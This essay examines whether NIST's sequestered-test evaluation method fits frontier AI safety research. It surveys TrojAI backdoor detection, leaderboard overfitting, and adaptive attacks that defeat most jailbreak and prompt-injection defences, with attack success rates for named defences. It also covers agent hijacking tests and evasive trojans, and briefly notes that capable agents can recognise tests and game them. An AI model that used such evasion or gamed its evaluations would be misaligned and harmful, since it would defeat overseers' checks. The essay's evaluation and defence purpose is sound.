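# Where NIST's way of evaluating research programmes breaks down for frontier AI safety

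## How NIST evaluates research programmes and what the method assumes

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the measurement laboratory of the US Department of Commerce. It maintains national standards for length, time and mass, and it also measures software. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021) traces this work to the late 1960s, when the institute began testing automated fingerprint identification, and counts hundreds of evaluations of thousands of AI systems since then. Most evaluations measured accuracy and how well it held up on noisier or unfamiliar data.

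Much of this work is for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious research projects for the US military, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which does the same for the intelligence services. For each programme, the agency (the sponsor) hires outside research teams (the performers) to work on one problem for several years, and NIST often serves as the evaluator. It builds a test that the teams have not seen, runs every team's system on it and reports comparable scores. This arrangement, the NIST evaluator model, is about four decades old.

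Government agencies now also sponsor research on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. In July 2025 the White House called for a programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, to be led by DARPA in partnership with NIST and the National Science Foundation (NSF). The obvious choice is to run it like the successful programmes in speech recognition and translation, but whether that would work again depends on conditions that those programmes met with almost no effort.

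### A round from start to finish

A programme runs in rounds, each with its own task, data, deadline and scores. The sponsor chooses a task and, usually with NIST's help, a metric for success. NIST collects data and splits it in two. It gives performers one part, with the correct answers, to develop their systems on, and keeps the other part as the test. By the deadline, each performer either runs its system on the test inputs and returns the output or, in the stricter version, sends NIST the software and never sees the test data. Test data withheld in this way are called a sequestered test set. NIST scores every entry with the same metric. The performers then meet at a workshop to explain what they built and try to work out why one approach beat another, and the sponsor sets a harder task for the next round.

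One example is DARPA's GALE programme, which ran from 2006 to 2011 and aimed to turn large volumes of foreign speech and text, above all Arabic and Mandarin Chinese, into something that English-speaking military personnel could use. That aim is too loose to score directly, because a sentence has many good translations and careful readers disagree about which is best. NIST, the independent evaluator, instead counted the edits that a system's output needed before it was fluent and accurate, according to NIST's *Past Projects*. If an editor has to add one word, delete one and replace two in a twenty-word sentence, that makes four edits for twenty words, or 20%, and a lower score is better. NIST ran this test every year, and every team translated the same unseen passages, so no team could score better by getting easier ones. GALE also had a "distillation" task, in which systems answered queries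 using foreign sources. For this task, NIST had annotators judge whether each response was relevant and count the separate "nuggets" of information in it.

Comparing systems fairly depends more on giving them the same inputs than on the metric. In TRANSTAC, another DARPA programme, performers built devices that let US soldiers hold spoken conversations with people who knew no English. *Performance Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Schlenoff, Scott and Balakirsky, 2011) describes two kinds of test that NIST ran on these devices. In live scenarios, military personnel and native speakers played roles and improvised, so the course of each conversation depended on the speakers and the device. In the offline test, NIST gave every system the same prerecorded utterances, first as audio and then as accurate transcripts, to separate speech recognition errors from translation errors. Bilingual judges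 rated the translations from −3 to +3 and counted how many of the concepts in each utterance came through. The live scenarios showed whether soldiers could use the devices, while the offline test provided the like-for-like comparison because its inputs didn't vary between systems.

### From fraud insurance to TREC

DARPA began to organise its speech and language research around common tasks in 1987, according to the abstract of a 2011 talk by the linguist Mark Liberman to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Liberman described the original motive as an attempt to guard against fraud. The abstract does not elaborate, but presumably the concern was that a team that designs its own test can pick one that makes its system look good, and a sponsor may not have the expertise to notice. A team cannot do this when the task is shared, the scoring is formal and somebody else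 holds the answers. Liberman's main point was that common tasks did far more than guard against fraud. They also let researchers talk to each other about the same problem, made it easier for newcomers to join, and helped results spread faster.

In 1991 DARPA asked NIST for a collection of documents on which researchers could test search engines. Existing collections were small. According to Soboroff's *Shared Data and Community Evaluations*, the pioneering Cranfield collection, from the 1960s, held 1,400 abstracts of aerospace engineering articles with 200 queries, and its successors stopped at about 10,000 documents. *Evaluating Multimedia and Language Tasks* (Soboroff, Awad and colleagues, 2020) puts DARPA's request at half a million documents, or two gigabytes of text, when a disk big enough to hold and search them cost around $10,000. Soboroff's slides give a figure of around a million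 documents, but even the lower figure is about fifty times the size of the largest earlier collections.

The hard part was the answer key. A test collection needs documents, queries and, for each query, a list of the documents that a good search should return. Researchers at the time thought that someone had to check every document against every query, which is hopeless at scale. For a later collection of 733 million web pages, at thirty seconds a page, Soboroff and colleagues arrive at almost 700 years of work for a single query. NIST proposed a shortcut called pooling:

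- Every participating system runs every query and returns a ranked list.
- Assessors read only the top results from all the lists together.
- Everything outside that pool counts as irrelevant.

Pooling works only if the systems are varied enough to find nearly all the relevant documents between them. NIST therefore also proposed to drop DARPA's usual closed evaluation and let teams from anywhere in the world take part. DARPA agreed, and NIST held the first Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) in 1992. But the answer key depends on the entrants, so a later and better system gets no credit for finding a relevant document that none of them ranked highly.

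Soboroff attributes TREC's success partly to money, because NIST could cover a cost that no single research group could and then give the result to everyone. He attributes the rest to the correction of faults in the datasets. Many teams worked on the same dataset, so its faults became apparent quickly, and NIST applied the lessons to the next year's dataset. Over time the community also settled on common ways to build test collections, run experiments and report results. NIST added more tasks from 1996 on, and a video track grew into a separate yearly evaluation, TRECVID, which has averaged about 75 teams a year.

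All of this testimony comes from people who built or used the evaluations, and none of them compares an evaluated programme with one that had no evaluation. Sponsors did keep commissioning evaluations from NIST, which is some evidence that they found them useful. After GALE, NIST ran evaluations for DARPA programmes on handwritten Arabic, informal foreign-language messages and cross-cultural dialogue, the last of which ended in 2025, and for an IARPA programme on searching text and speech in languages with little training data. *Lessons Learned in Evaluating DARPA Advanced Military Technologies* (Schlenoff, Weiss and Steves, 2010) describes six years of work on TRANSTAC and on a programme for sensors that soldiers wear, and gives NIST's role its formal title, Independent Evaluation Team.

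### The TrojAI harness

Unlike these programmes, IARPA's TrojAI dealt at least partly with the safety of AI models, and it is the closest thing to a precedent for evaluating frontier safety research in this way. It studied trojans, or backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone trains into a model and that appear only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, gives the example of a system for detecting network intrusions. An attacker who poisons the system's training data can later get hostile traffic past it by including the trigger, even though the system looks fine in ordinary tests.

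The programme had a specific threat model, meaning an account of who attacks, how, and what the defender can see. It assumed that an organisation gets a finished AI model from a contractor or a public repository and can see little or nothing of the training data or process. Before using the model, the organisation wants an automated tool to check it for trojans. IARPA started the programme in 2020 with this detection task. In 2022 it added mitigation, which means removing a trojan's effect while keeping as much of the model's normal accuracy as possible.

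Each test case in TrojAI was an entire trained model, rather than a passage of text as in GALE. The evaluators produced 19,264 of these models, roughly half with trojans. The leaderboard's main measure for detection rounds could be ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen trojaned model above a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.0.

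NIST could have sent performers the test models and asked for answers by return. Reese and colleagues explain why it did not. A research team with the models in its hands could step in manually, perhaps even solve the cases by human inspection, and the programme wanted automatic tools. People who looked at a model's inputs and outputs might also learn things about the trojans that the tool was supposed to discover without them. So the software travelled to the data:

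1. A team registers and names a point of contact at its institution. NIST does not vet the code that teams submit, and if something odd happens on a government machine it needs a person to call.
2. The team packs its detector into a container, a single file that holds the program together with all the software libraries it needs, and shares the file with NIST through Google Drive.
3. NIST's test machine checks for new files about every ten minutes. Security policy forbids incoming connections, so the machine has to start every exchange itself.
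4. The machine copies the container into a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own share of the hardware, and cuts the network. The detector can reach neither the internet nor the local network, and no run can affect another.
5. The detector examines the sequestered models. NIST computes the scores, posts them on a public leaderboard and sends the logs to the submitting team alone.

Teams could first try their container on a separate server with a few public models, since research code often crashes when someone other than its author runs it. NIST limited how often a team could submit. For an official score, the container also had to be able to retrain itself on a new population of similar models, so that the detector would remain usable after the round. Each round normally had three sets of models, one public set for training and two that NIST kept back, although the rounds on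 large language models had no second hidden set. The evaluators also ran each official submission on the public models and compared the two scores, because a detector that does much better on models it could train on has learnt features specific to those models.

The isolation prevents a submission from harming NIST's network or taking the test data out. Isolation suits the task because a detector is an ordinary program, and the model it inspects is a file that the program opens, runs or takes apart.

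Even under these conditions, the answer key caused problems. The evaluators knew which models they had poisoned, but a model without a planted trojan can still have faults that look like one from the outside. A badly trained classifier may consistently confuse two kinds of image, and a well-trained one may still fail on an adversarial example, an input altered specifically to cause a mistake. Such faults led to false positives throughout TrojAI. The evaluators responded by building test models that were as accurate and as hard to fool as they could reasonably make them. This made the scores more meaningful, but it also meant that the test models had fewer of these faults than the models an organisation is likely to find on the internet.

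### AITE, the current form

In July 2026 NIST opened a sequestered testbed, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Its first tests are for vision-language models, which take text and images and answer in text. In the project's road map, NIST (2026) gives contamination as a main reason for hiding the test data. Developers train current models on text and images from the internet, so a published test can end up in the training data. A high score may then show only that the model was trained on the answers.

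Data providers contribute an original dataset that others cannot access, along with a meaningful task to perform on it. In return, they get careful measurements of how leading models perform on their own problem. Model providers contribute the models and learn how they compare with others on the same data and metrics. NIST, as a neutral third party, publishes scores by model name, with measures of uncertainty.

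NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, none of which concerns whether a model is dangerous. One is on quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that hold single electrons and are difficult to tune. It has 641 trials and is scored by mean squared error. Another is on curating variants in the human genome, and has 10,000 trials scored by average error rate. The third is on recognising emergencies in public safety imagery. It has 3,000 trials and is scored by a detection cost function, which weighs missed events against false alarms.

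AITE keeps the hidden data, the common metric and the public leaderboard of the older research programmes, but it has no sponsor with a goal and relies on volunteers rather than funded teams. NIST queues models as they arrive and tests them as capacity allows, whereas the older programmes ran rounds with deadlines. The project is also very young, and started with results from a single model, which the site calls "Example Model 1" and dates to autumn 2025. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests, in four phases whose timing depends on capacity and on how many people want to take part. AITE is so far weak evidence that the method can keep up with frontier models, but it does show that NIST's evaluators still regard a hidden test set as the right answer to contamination.

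### Scoring a method and judging a system

The NIST evaluator model measures how often a trojan detector is right over many models, which is what the researcher who invented the detector wants to know. An agency about to install one particular model wants to know whether that model has a trojan, and a leaderboard score alone is not enough to tell.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half of the models in a test population have trojans, as in TrojAI, 90% of its alarms are correct. But suppose an agency uses the same detector, and only one in every hundred models from its suppliers has a trojan. Out of 1,000 models, the detector flags 9 of the 10 with trojans and 99 of the 990 clean ones, so only 9 of its 108 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. Its ROC-AUC is the same in both cases because ROC-AUC does not depend on how common trojans are.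 This makes ROC-AUC a fair way to compare methods, but it also means the agency can't tell from ROC-AUC how likely an alarm is to be correct.

The other gap is that an error rate applies only to the kind of model on which NIST measured it, which may differ from the model at hand. Reese and colleagues report that detection techniques that work on image models often fail on language models, so good results on image classifiers are weak evidence that a technique will work on a chatbot.

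Scoring methods is still worthwhile. An inspector who declares a model clean is only as credible as their record on models whose true condition was known, and a NIST-style evaluation can provide that record. Judging a particular system comes after that, and also requires knowing who built it, what it can do, where it will run and what happens if it fails. Safety is even harder to judge, because people use the word to mean several different things. NIST acknowledged this in its 2021 draft, noting that some researchers split safety into specification, robustness and assurance, and that it was itself still looking into formal methods and practices from fields such as healthcare and insurance.

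### The NIST centre and its names

Another part of NIST, its centre for testing advanced AI, evaluates particular systems. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST (NIST, 2025). In September 2026, Croxton (2026) reported in *'Super Intelligence'* on President Trump's attempt to rebrand AI under that name, and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its current documents use "SI" in place of "AI".

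The centre's mandate has changed less than its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It assesses American and foreign systems and the state of international competition, and it looks for security weaknesses in adversaries' systems, including backdoors. It also represents the United States abroad in opposing what the mandate calls burdensome regulation of American technology. It mostly produces assessments of named models. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026 and has also assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose trained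 parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The backdoor item in the mandate covers the same problem as TrojAI, but from the buyer's point of view. The mandate does not include scoring competing research teams for a sponsor, however, and the people who have done that work are in other parts of NIST. Soboroff's Retrieval Group belongs to the Information Technology Laboratory, and the Intelligent Systems Division tested the TRANSTAC devices. According to NIST's list of its AI news, which has separate items for the centre's model evaluations, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division launched AITE. When the centre became CAISI, its mandate, as quoted by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, included working with the Information Technology Laboratory on voluntary standards, which suggests that the two were separate units.

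So a sponsor who wants a hidden test of safety methods on frontier models would need both NIST's divisions, which have long experience with rounds, metrics and sequestered data, and its centre, which has the working relationship with the companies that build frontier models.

### What came of the AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The plan includes a technology development programme, led by DARPA in collaboration with CAISI and NSF, on AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. Interpretability research tries to explain how a model arrives at its behaviour. Control research looks for ways to keep a system within the limits its operators set. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to withstand deliberate attack.

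The result is a programme called AI Forge. In January 2026 its organisers brought eight frontier AI companies together with chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies to agree on research problems. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the guide for university teams published that June, divides the work into the plan's three subjects and poses broad questions under each. One is whether researchers can find the internal mechanisms that cause a model's decision, and so predict how it will behave under stress. Another is whether they can build a sandbox, a closed environment for an AI agent, with provable limits on what the agent may do. A challenge on evaluation is to develop tests whose results predict how an agent will perform in real use. DARPA poses it on the grounds that static benchmarks don't predict this, partly because capable agents can learn that they are in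 a test and game it.

Many universities responded to the request for information, and DARPA's *AI Forge* programme page reports nearly 130 answers. NSF announced that a forum run by a nonprofit would open in summer 2026. The forum now exists, and Riverside Research administers it. GovSignals, the company that operates the forum's website, lists 15 challenges on its *AI Forge Research Forum* page. According to that page, the first funding cycle has closed and the next has no published schedule. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* lists 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes, but it is undated and still uses the name CAISI, so its figures may be out of date. The only demonstrable results of the plan's request are a research agenda, a forum and one call for proposals.

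The first cycle capped each project at $1.5 million for twelve months of work, which is modest by the standards of frontier AI. The cap covered labour and overheads but not computing.

AI Forge is also not much like GALE or TrojAI. Each university may submit one abstract per cycle, on one challenge. A governing council chooses which teams present at a pitch day and then picks the winners, who demonstrate their results to the council at the end. The published steps do not include a common hidden test. With 15 challenges to choose from, two teams may never attempt the same task, in which case their results cannot be ranked against each other. The centre is listed as a government sponsor, alongside DARPA, NSF, IARPA and several military commands.

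This could change. The organisers intend to revise the challenges every six months, and the guide itself insists on rigorous benchmarks for interpretability methods. A later cycle might well set one task for everybody and ask NIST to score it. Before anyone designs that round, it is worth asking whether frontier safety research meets the conditions under which such rounds have worked. There are six:

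1. The test set does not react, so the cases stay the same whatever defence the performers build.
2. The systems under test do not know that they are in a test, so they behave there as they would in use.
3. The evaluator can afford a test population large enough to tell a good method from a lucky one.
4. The evaluator can publish the results, so that teams learn from one another and outsiders can check the scores.
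5. The sponsor's interests are open, so that everyone can see what the programme is for and whether the evaluator is independent.
6. The target holds still for about a year, which is roughly the time it takes to build a test, run a round and act on the scores.

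## Hidden test sets and attackers who adapt

A team that submits repeatedly can adapt to a hidden test set, because each score reveals a little about the cases in it. Statisticians have worked out how much harm this can do and how to limit it. Security research also has to deal with attackers, who can study a finished defence and then look for an attack that beats it. This is the harder problem, because a fixed test, hidden or not, contains only attacks chosen by people who had not seen the defence.

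### Learning from the leaderboard

Suppose a team submits k systems during a round to a test with n cases. Each score estimates how a system would do on all cases of the same kind, with some error due to chance. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) describes how large that error can get. If the team settles on all k systems before it sees any score, the largest error grows roughly as √((log k)/n). It grows slowly with k because a very lucky score is exponentially rare in a large test. If the team chooses each system after seeing the earlier scores, the error can grow as √(k/n). With 10,000 cases and 1,000 submissions, and ignoring constant factors, the error is about 3 percentage points in the first case and about 32 in the second.

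*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that a team could reach the larger error without knowing anything about the subject. If the answer key has n yes-or-no labels, such as "trojaned" or "clean", the team can submit k lists of random guesses. About half of them score above 50% by luck, typically by around 1/√n. The team keeps only those lists and takes their majority vote on each case. Each vote leans towards the right answer by about 1/√n. Adding up the votes multiplies this lean by the number of votes, but multiplies the random noise only by the square root of that number. The majority therefore beats chance by roughly √k × 1/√n, or √(k/n).

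Blum and Hardt simulated this with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. They used the scoring rule of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. The final entry scored much better than chance on the leaderboard, but no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels.

Honest researchers can produce the same effect by accident. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst with 10,000 cases for training, 10,000 set aside for testing (the holdout), and 10,000 variables that are pure noise. The analyst looks for variables that correlate with the label in the training data, checks each correlation on the holdout, and discards those that fail the check. When the analyst builds a classifier from the best 500 variables and tests it on the same holdout, it appears to be over 63%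 accurate, although no classifier can do better than 50% on this data. The analyst had already used the holdout to choose the variables, so it was no longer an independent test.

### Two ways to limit the leak

Both remedies work by giving the team less information. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, had shown that it is possible in principle to answer a number of adaptively chosen questions that is exponential in n, and still answer them accurately. The 2015 paper turns this into a practical procedure called Thresholdout:

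1. The analyst asks for a measurement, such as the accuracy of a classifier.
2. The algorithm computes it on both the training data and the holdout.
3. If the two figures agree to within a threshold, which includes some random noise, the algorithm returns the training figure. The analyst could have worked that out alone, so the answer gives away almost nothing about the holdout.
4. If they disagree, the algorithm returns the holdout figure with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering.

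On the noise data, this procedure prevented the false 63% accuracy. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the variables informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. NIST could use the same procedure in a programme like TrojAI, since its evaluators already ran official submissions on both the public models and the hidden ones.

Blum and Hardt's even simpler remedy, the Ladder, compares each new submission with the team's best so far. If the new one is better by at least a set step, the team sees its score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the team sees its old best score again. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a step of 0.05 allows at most about 20 improvements, however many systems the team submits. A smaller step gives finer scores but reveals more information, and the best compromise has an error of roughly the cube root of (log k)/n. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases and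 1,000 submissions, this is about 9 points rather than 32. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the rate from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4) with a randomised version. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can do better than √((log k)/n), even if the team never adapts.

The drawback is that a team learns very little from a failed experiment. This matters more in a research programme than in a prize competition, because teams at the workshop want to know which ideas made things worse, and by how much. For TrojAI, NIST instead listed the results of every submission on its website and relied on a compulsory wait between submissions to keep k small.

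### How much overfitting happens in practice

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found surprisingly little evidence of substantial overfitting in over a hundred Kaggle competitions. It compared the public rankings, based on data that teams had submitted against repeatedly, with the final rankings, which used separate data only once. Blum and Hardt saw the same in a Kaggle competition on photo quality, where 200 teams made about 1,800 submissions. Rescoring all the submissions with the Ladder hardly changed the ranking.

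One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that people mostly use a leaderboard to see whether their latest system is clearly better than their last, which amounts to running the Ladder by hand. Another, from Feldman and colleagues, is that overfitting is harder when there are many possible answers. Their best attempt to overfit ImageNet, an image benchmark with 1,000 categories and 50,000 test images, gained only about 3 percentage points from 5,000 queries. Trojan detection lacks this protection because there are only two possible answers.

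TrojAI seems to have avoided the problem anyway. Reese and colleagues ran the detectors from the February 2021 image classification round on the public models and on both hidden sets. Performers had received scores on one hidden set throughout the round, so if a team had fitted its detector to those scores, the detector should have done better on that set than on the other. The submission histories that the report examines don't show this difference. Detectors often did better on the public models than on the hidden ones, which is what the hidden sets were meant to reveal. Nobody can repeat this check on the language-model rounds, because they had only one hidden set.

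Detectors' performance did not hold up on other rounds. The evaluators took detectors from three image rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, and ran them on models from the other rounds. One team's detector from the December 2020 round did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the rounds before and after. Another team's detectors carried over better with each round, but even its last ones did only reasonably well on the December models. Across the whole programme, Reese and colleagues found that many detectors still worked on a new model architecture but were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the kind of trigger. NIST warns on its old leaderboards that a score applies only to the dataset behind it and does not measure a detector's general quality.

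So the hidden test gave a fair estimate of how each detector would do on more models of the same kind. But modest changes in the models made that estimate useless, and NIST made those changes without trying to defeat any particular detector, as an attacker would.

### The worst case and the average

The argument that a fixed test cannot establish robustness has four steps:

1. To call a defence robust is to make a claim about the worst case, namely that no attack within the attacker's means will succeed.
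2. A test set is a sample of attacks, so a score on it estimates how the defence does on average over the attacks that the sample represents.
3. The best attack succeeds at least as often as the average one. Apart from sampling error, the score is therefore an upper bound on how robust the defence is.
4. Attackers can study or probe a defence before they choose an attack, so the attacks it meets in use will be closer to the worst case than to the average.

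If this is right, a defence that fails a fixed test is certainly weak, but one that passes may be weak too.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the attacks in a pool gets past a defence. A fixed test of 300 attacks from that pool will contain no successful attack 74% of the time (0.999 to the power of 300), and the leaderboard will show a perfect score. An attacker who draws 5,000 attacks from the same pool will succeed at least once more than 99% of the time. A bigger test would help here, since 3,000 attacks would reveal the weakness 95% of the time. But this attacker draws at random. An attacker who learns from each failure will soon use attacks that are nothing like those in the pool, and testing more attacks from the pool will then hardly help.

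A sponsor could reasonably reject the first step for a spam filter. Most attackers are not very determined, and a filter that stops the lazy ones may be worth having even if an expert can get past it. A fixed test can reasonably measure whether it stops them, as long as the test's attacks resemble the ones people actually use. This objection fails where a single success does serious damage, as when someone hides a trojan in a military system.

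Replacing the test with a proof would also avoid the argument. Reese and colleagues describe ordinary trojan defences as a cat-and-mouse game in which adaptive attacks easily break defences built on rules of thumb. They call for more methods with guarantees that cover every attack of a specified type, but say that no current method can guarantee it has removed a trojan completely.

### Weaker triggers in TrojAI

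TrojAI offers a mild version of this test. To enter a round, a trojaned model had to have a trigger that worked reliably. In the language-model round of April 2024, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the trigger produces the attacker's chosen behaviour) had to be above 95% for every trigger in the model. But a trojan that works only occasionally may be enough for an attacker if thousands of people use the model or the attacker can try the trigger many times, and it may be less conspicuous.

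NIST had trained some models that failed to qualify because their triggers were too weak, and the evaluators used them to see how much the detectors depended on strong triggers. For the April 2024 round, they ran the best detector from each of the top four teams on 12 such models. All four detectors had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the original test. On these models their scores diverged, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing.

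The evaluators did the same for a round on question answering from August 2023, with much more reassuring results. The weaker triggers mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale where the original round had required more than 0.75. The evaluators reran all of the performers' submissions up to March 2024, and the median loss of ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. A detector's original score had no strong relation to the size of its drop, so the small median loss was not due to poor detectors having little to lose.

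The size of the drop in the 2024 round is very uncertain because there were only 12 models. I would still give it some weight, because the four detectors had been indistinguishable on the leaderboard and turned out to differ a great deal. The two rounds also differed in many ways, so it is hard to say why one set of detectors coped and the other did not. Neither experiment involved an attacker. NIST had produced and rejected these models itself, and nobody had designed them to evade the detectors. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that TrojAI explored advanced attacks only to a limited extent and that many early rounds used simple ones.

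### Attacks made for the defence

Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers learned years ago that defences must be tested against attackers who adapt. From about 2017 on, they repeatedly broke published defences, including ones from leading conferences, with variants of simple, known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts this history and argues that researchers working on language models have forgotten it. They now often test a defence on a fixed list of old attacks, or run a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it to the defence. Cryptographers, by contrast, have assumed since the nineteenth century that the attacker knows how the system works.

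DARPA announced its programme on the subject, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), in 2019, when image classifiers were still the main concern. The programme produced a shared test bed called Armory, on which researchers can run a chosen attack against a chosen defence under repeatable conditions. This brings some of the NIST model's discipline to security testing, because two teams can test their defences against the same attack. But the test bed only runs the attacks that people give it, so somebody still has to work out what would beat a new defence.

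Nasr and colleagues did that work for 12 defences. Some were against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to do something its developer has ruled out. Others were against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the model reads. For each defence, the team picked the automated method that seemed most likely to succeed, adapted it, and gave it plenty of computing power. The team also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand. For most of the 12, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero.

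| Defence | Approach | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Make the user's real request stand out | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tried |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detector | Above 90% |
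| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check on the input | Every case tried |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Three of these defences can be compared directly on one benchmark. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Running more of the same fixed attacks would only have made these low estimates more precise. The automated attack on MELON was already fairly successful without inside knowledge and improved by 19 points with it, which isolates the value of that knowledge.

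People did better than automated search on the subset of scenarios where Nasr and colleagues compared the two. The search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human participant succeeded every time. This compares the best of several hundred people with one program, but real defences also face many people at once.

The defences may still be useful despite these figures. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can stop unsophisticated attacks, and they deliberately ignored the cost of an attack. A defence that falls only after a day on a cluster of expensive processors still stops some attackers, because they cannot afford that much computing. The figures also cannot be used to rank the defences, because the team followed each defence's original test procedure and chose a different attack for each. PIGuard's 71% therefore does not prove that it is better than MetaSecAlign.

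NIST's comparisons depend on giving every team the same inputs, but an adaptive test has to tailor its attacks to each defence. The evaluator can instead hold the attacker's resources constant, with the same number of people, the same time and computing budget, and the same knowledge of the design for each defence. Attackers are harder to standardise than inputs, because they differ in skill and get better with practice.

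### The NIST centre's hijacking tests

NIST's centre came to the same view about adaptation early on. *CAISI's Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* was first released in January 2025, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute. It describes tests of agent hijacking, which is prompt injection against an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for its user with tools such as email and file storage. The attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read and tries to make it do a different, harmful task.

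The centre used AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack, and banking. It tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's standard attacks. The strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time. The centre and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the workspace tasks, and tested them on the remaining ones. The success rate rose to 81%, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

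The centre still used hidden test data, holding out some tasks to check that the attacks were generally effective and had not just been fitted to a few cases. The split between development and test data is the same as in any NIST round, but here it guards against overfitting by the attacker. The experiment covered one model, which is now old, so the 81% figure is of little interest today. The jump from 11% still matters, because anybody who had relied on the standard test would have badly misjudged the risk.

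A second experiment measured the effect of repeated attempts. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% after 25 attempts at each. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, nearly all cases would have succeeded by the 25th. Instead, a fifth resisted all 25 attempts, which suggests that they were much harder than average. So the earlier calculation with 5,000 random tries overstates what an attacker gains by repeating the same thing. Attackers gain more from new ideas than from more attempts, which is another reason to test with people who can come up with them.

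### Letting the evaluator stage the contest

The best reply is that the NIST model does not require a fixed set of attacks. The evaluator can recruit attackers as well as defenders, let each side see what the other has done, and score both.

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS that tried this with trojans. The paper explains that TrojAI and similar work had produced detectors with ROC-AUC scores above 0.9, but mostly against trojans that nobody had tried to hide from detectors, so the competition included a track for attackers. Each entrant trained 200 small image classifiers with trojans that had to work at least 97% of the time, and uploaded them to a server that ran existing detectors on them. Entries did better when the best detector's score was lower.

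The best detector scored 0.94 on ordinary trojans and 0.74 on the organisers' own evasive trojans. On the top three entries, it scored between 0.49 and 0.54, about the level of guessing. The scoring was flawed because entrants could gain by pushing some detectors below 0.5, even though a detector that is reliably wrong becomes useful if its answers are reversed. Mazeika and colleagues report that the winning entries were still harder to detect than the organisers' trojans after allowing for this.

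For the final round, the organisers used the method with the second-best score, from the team NJUST, to make 1,000 new classifiers, half of them with trojans. Three well-known detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.60 on these. But competitors could bring new detectors, and two of these detectors scored a perfect 1.0, while a third reached 0.997. One of the perfect scores went to Di Tang, who had also made the most evasive trojans in the earlier round.

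Mazeika and colleagues draw the encouraging conclusion that a trojan which fools every existing detector may still be easy to catch with a new one. That seems right, but the result depended heavily on the order of moves. The attackers worked against detectors that were already public, and the defenders then worked against the attackers' finished method. Nobody got to attack the perfect detectors. If the competition had stopped one round earlier, trojans would have seemed undetectable, and one more round might have reversed the result again. The test was also very small in scale. The classifiers in these two rounds only recognised handwritten digits, partly because the organisers did not want to create dangerous trojans in serious models.

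NIST has used a similar structure. In its GenAI evaluation, which began in 2024, some teams build generators that try to produce text people would take for human writing, and others build detectors that try to distinguish it from the real thing. The detectors are therefore tested on text from opponents who want them to fail. This is good evidence that NIST can organise such a contest, but weaker evidence about safety research, since the generators only have to imitate human writing and don't have to get a model to do anything harmful.

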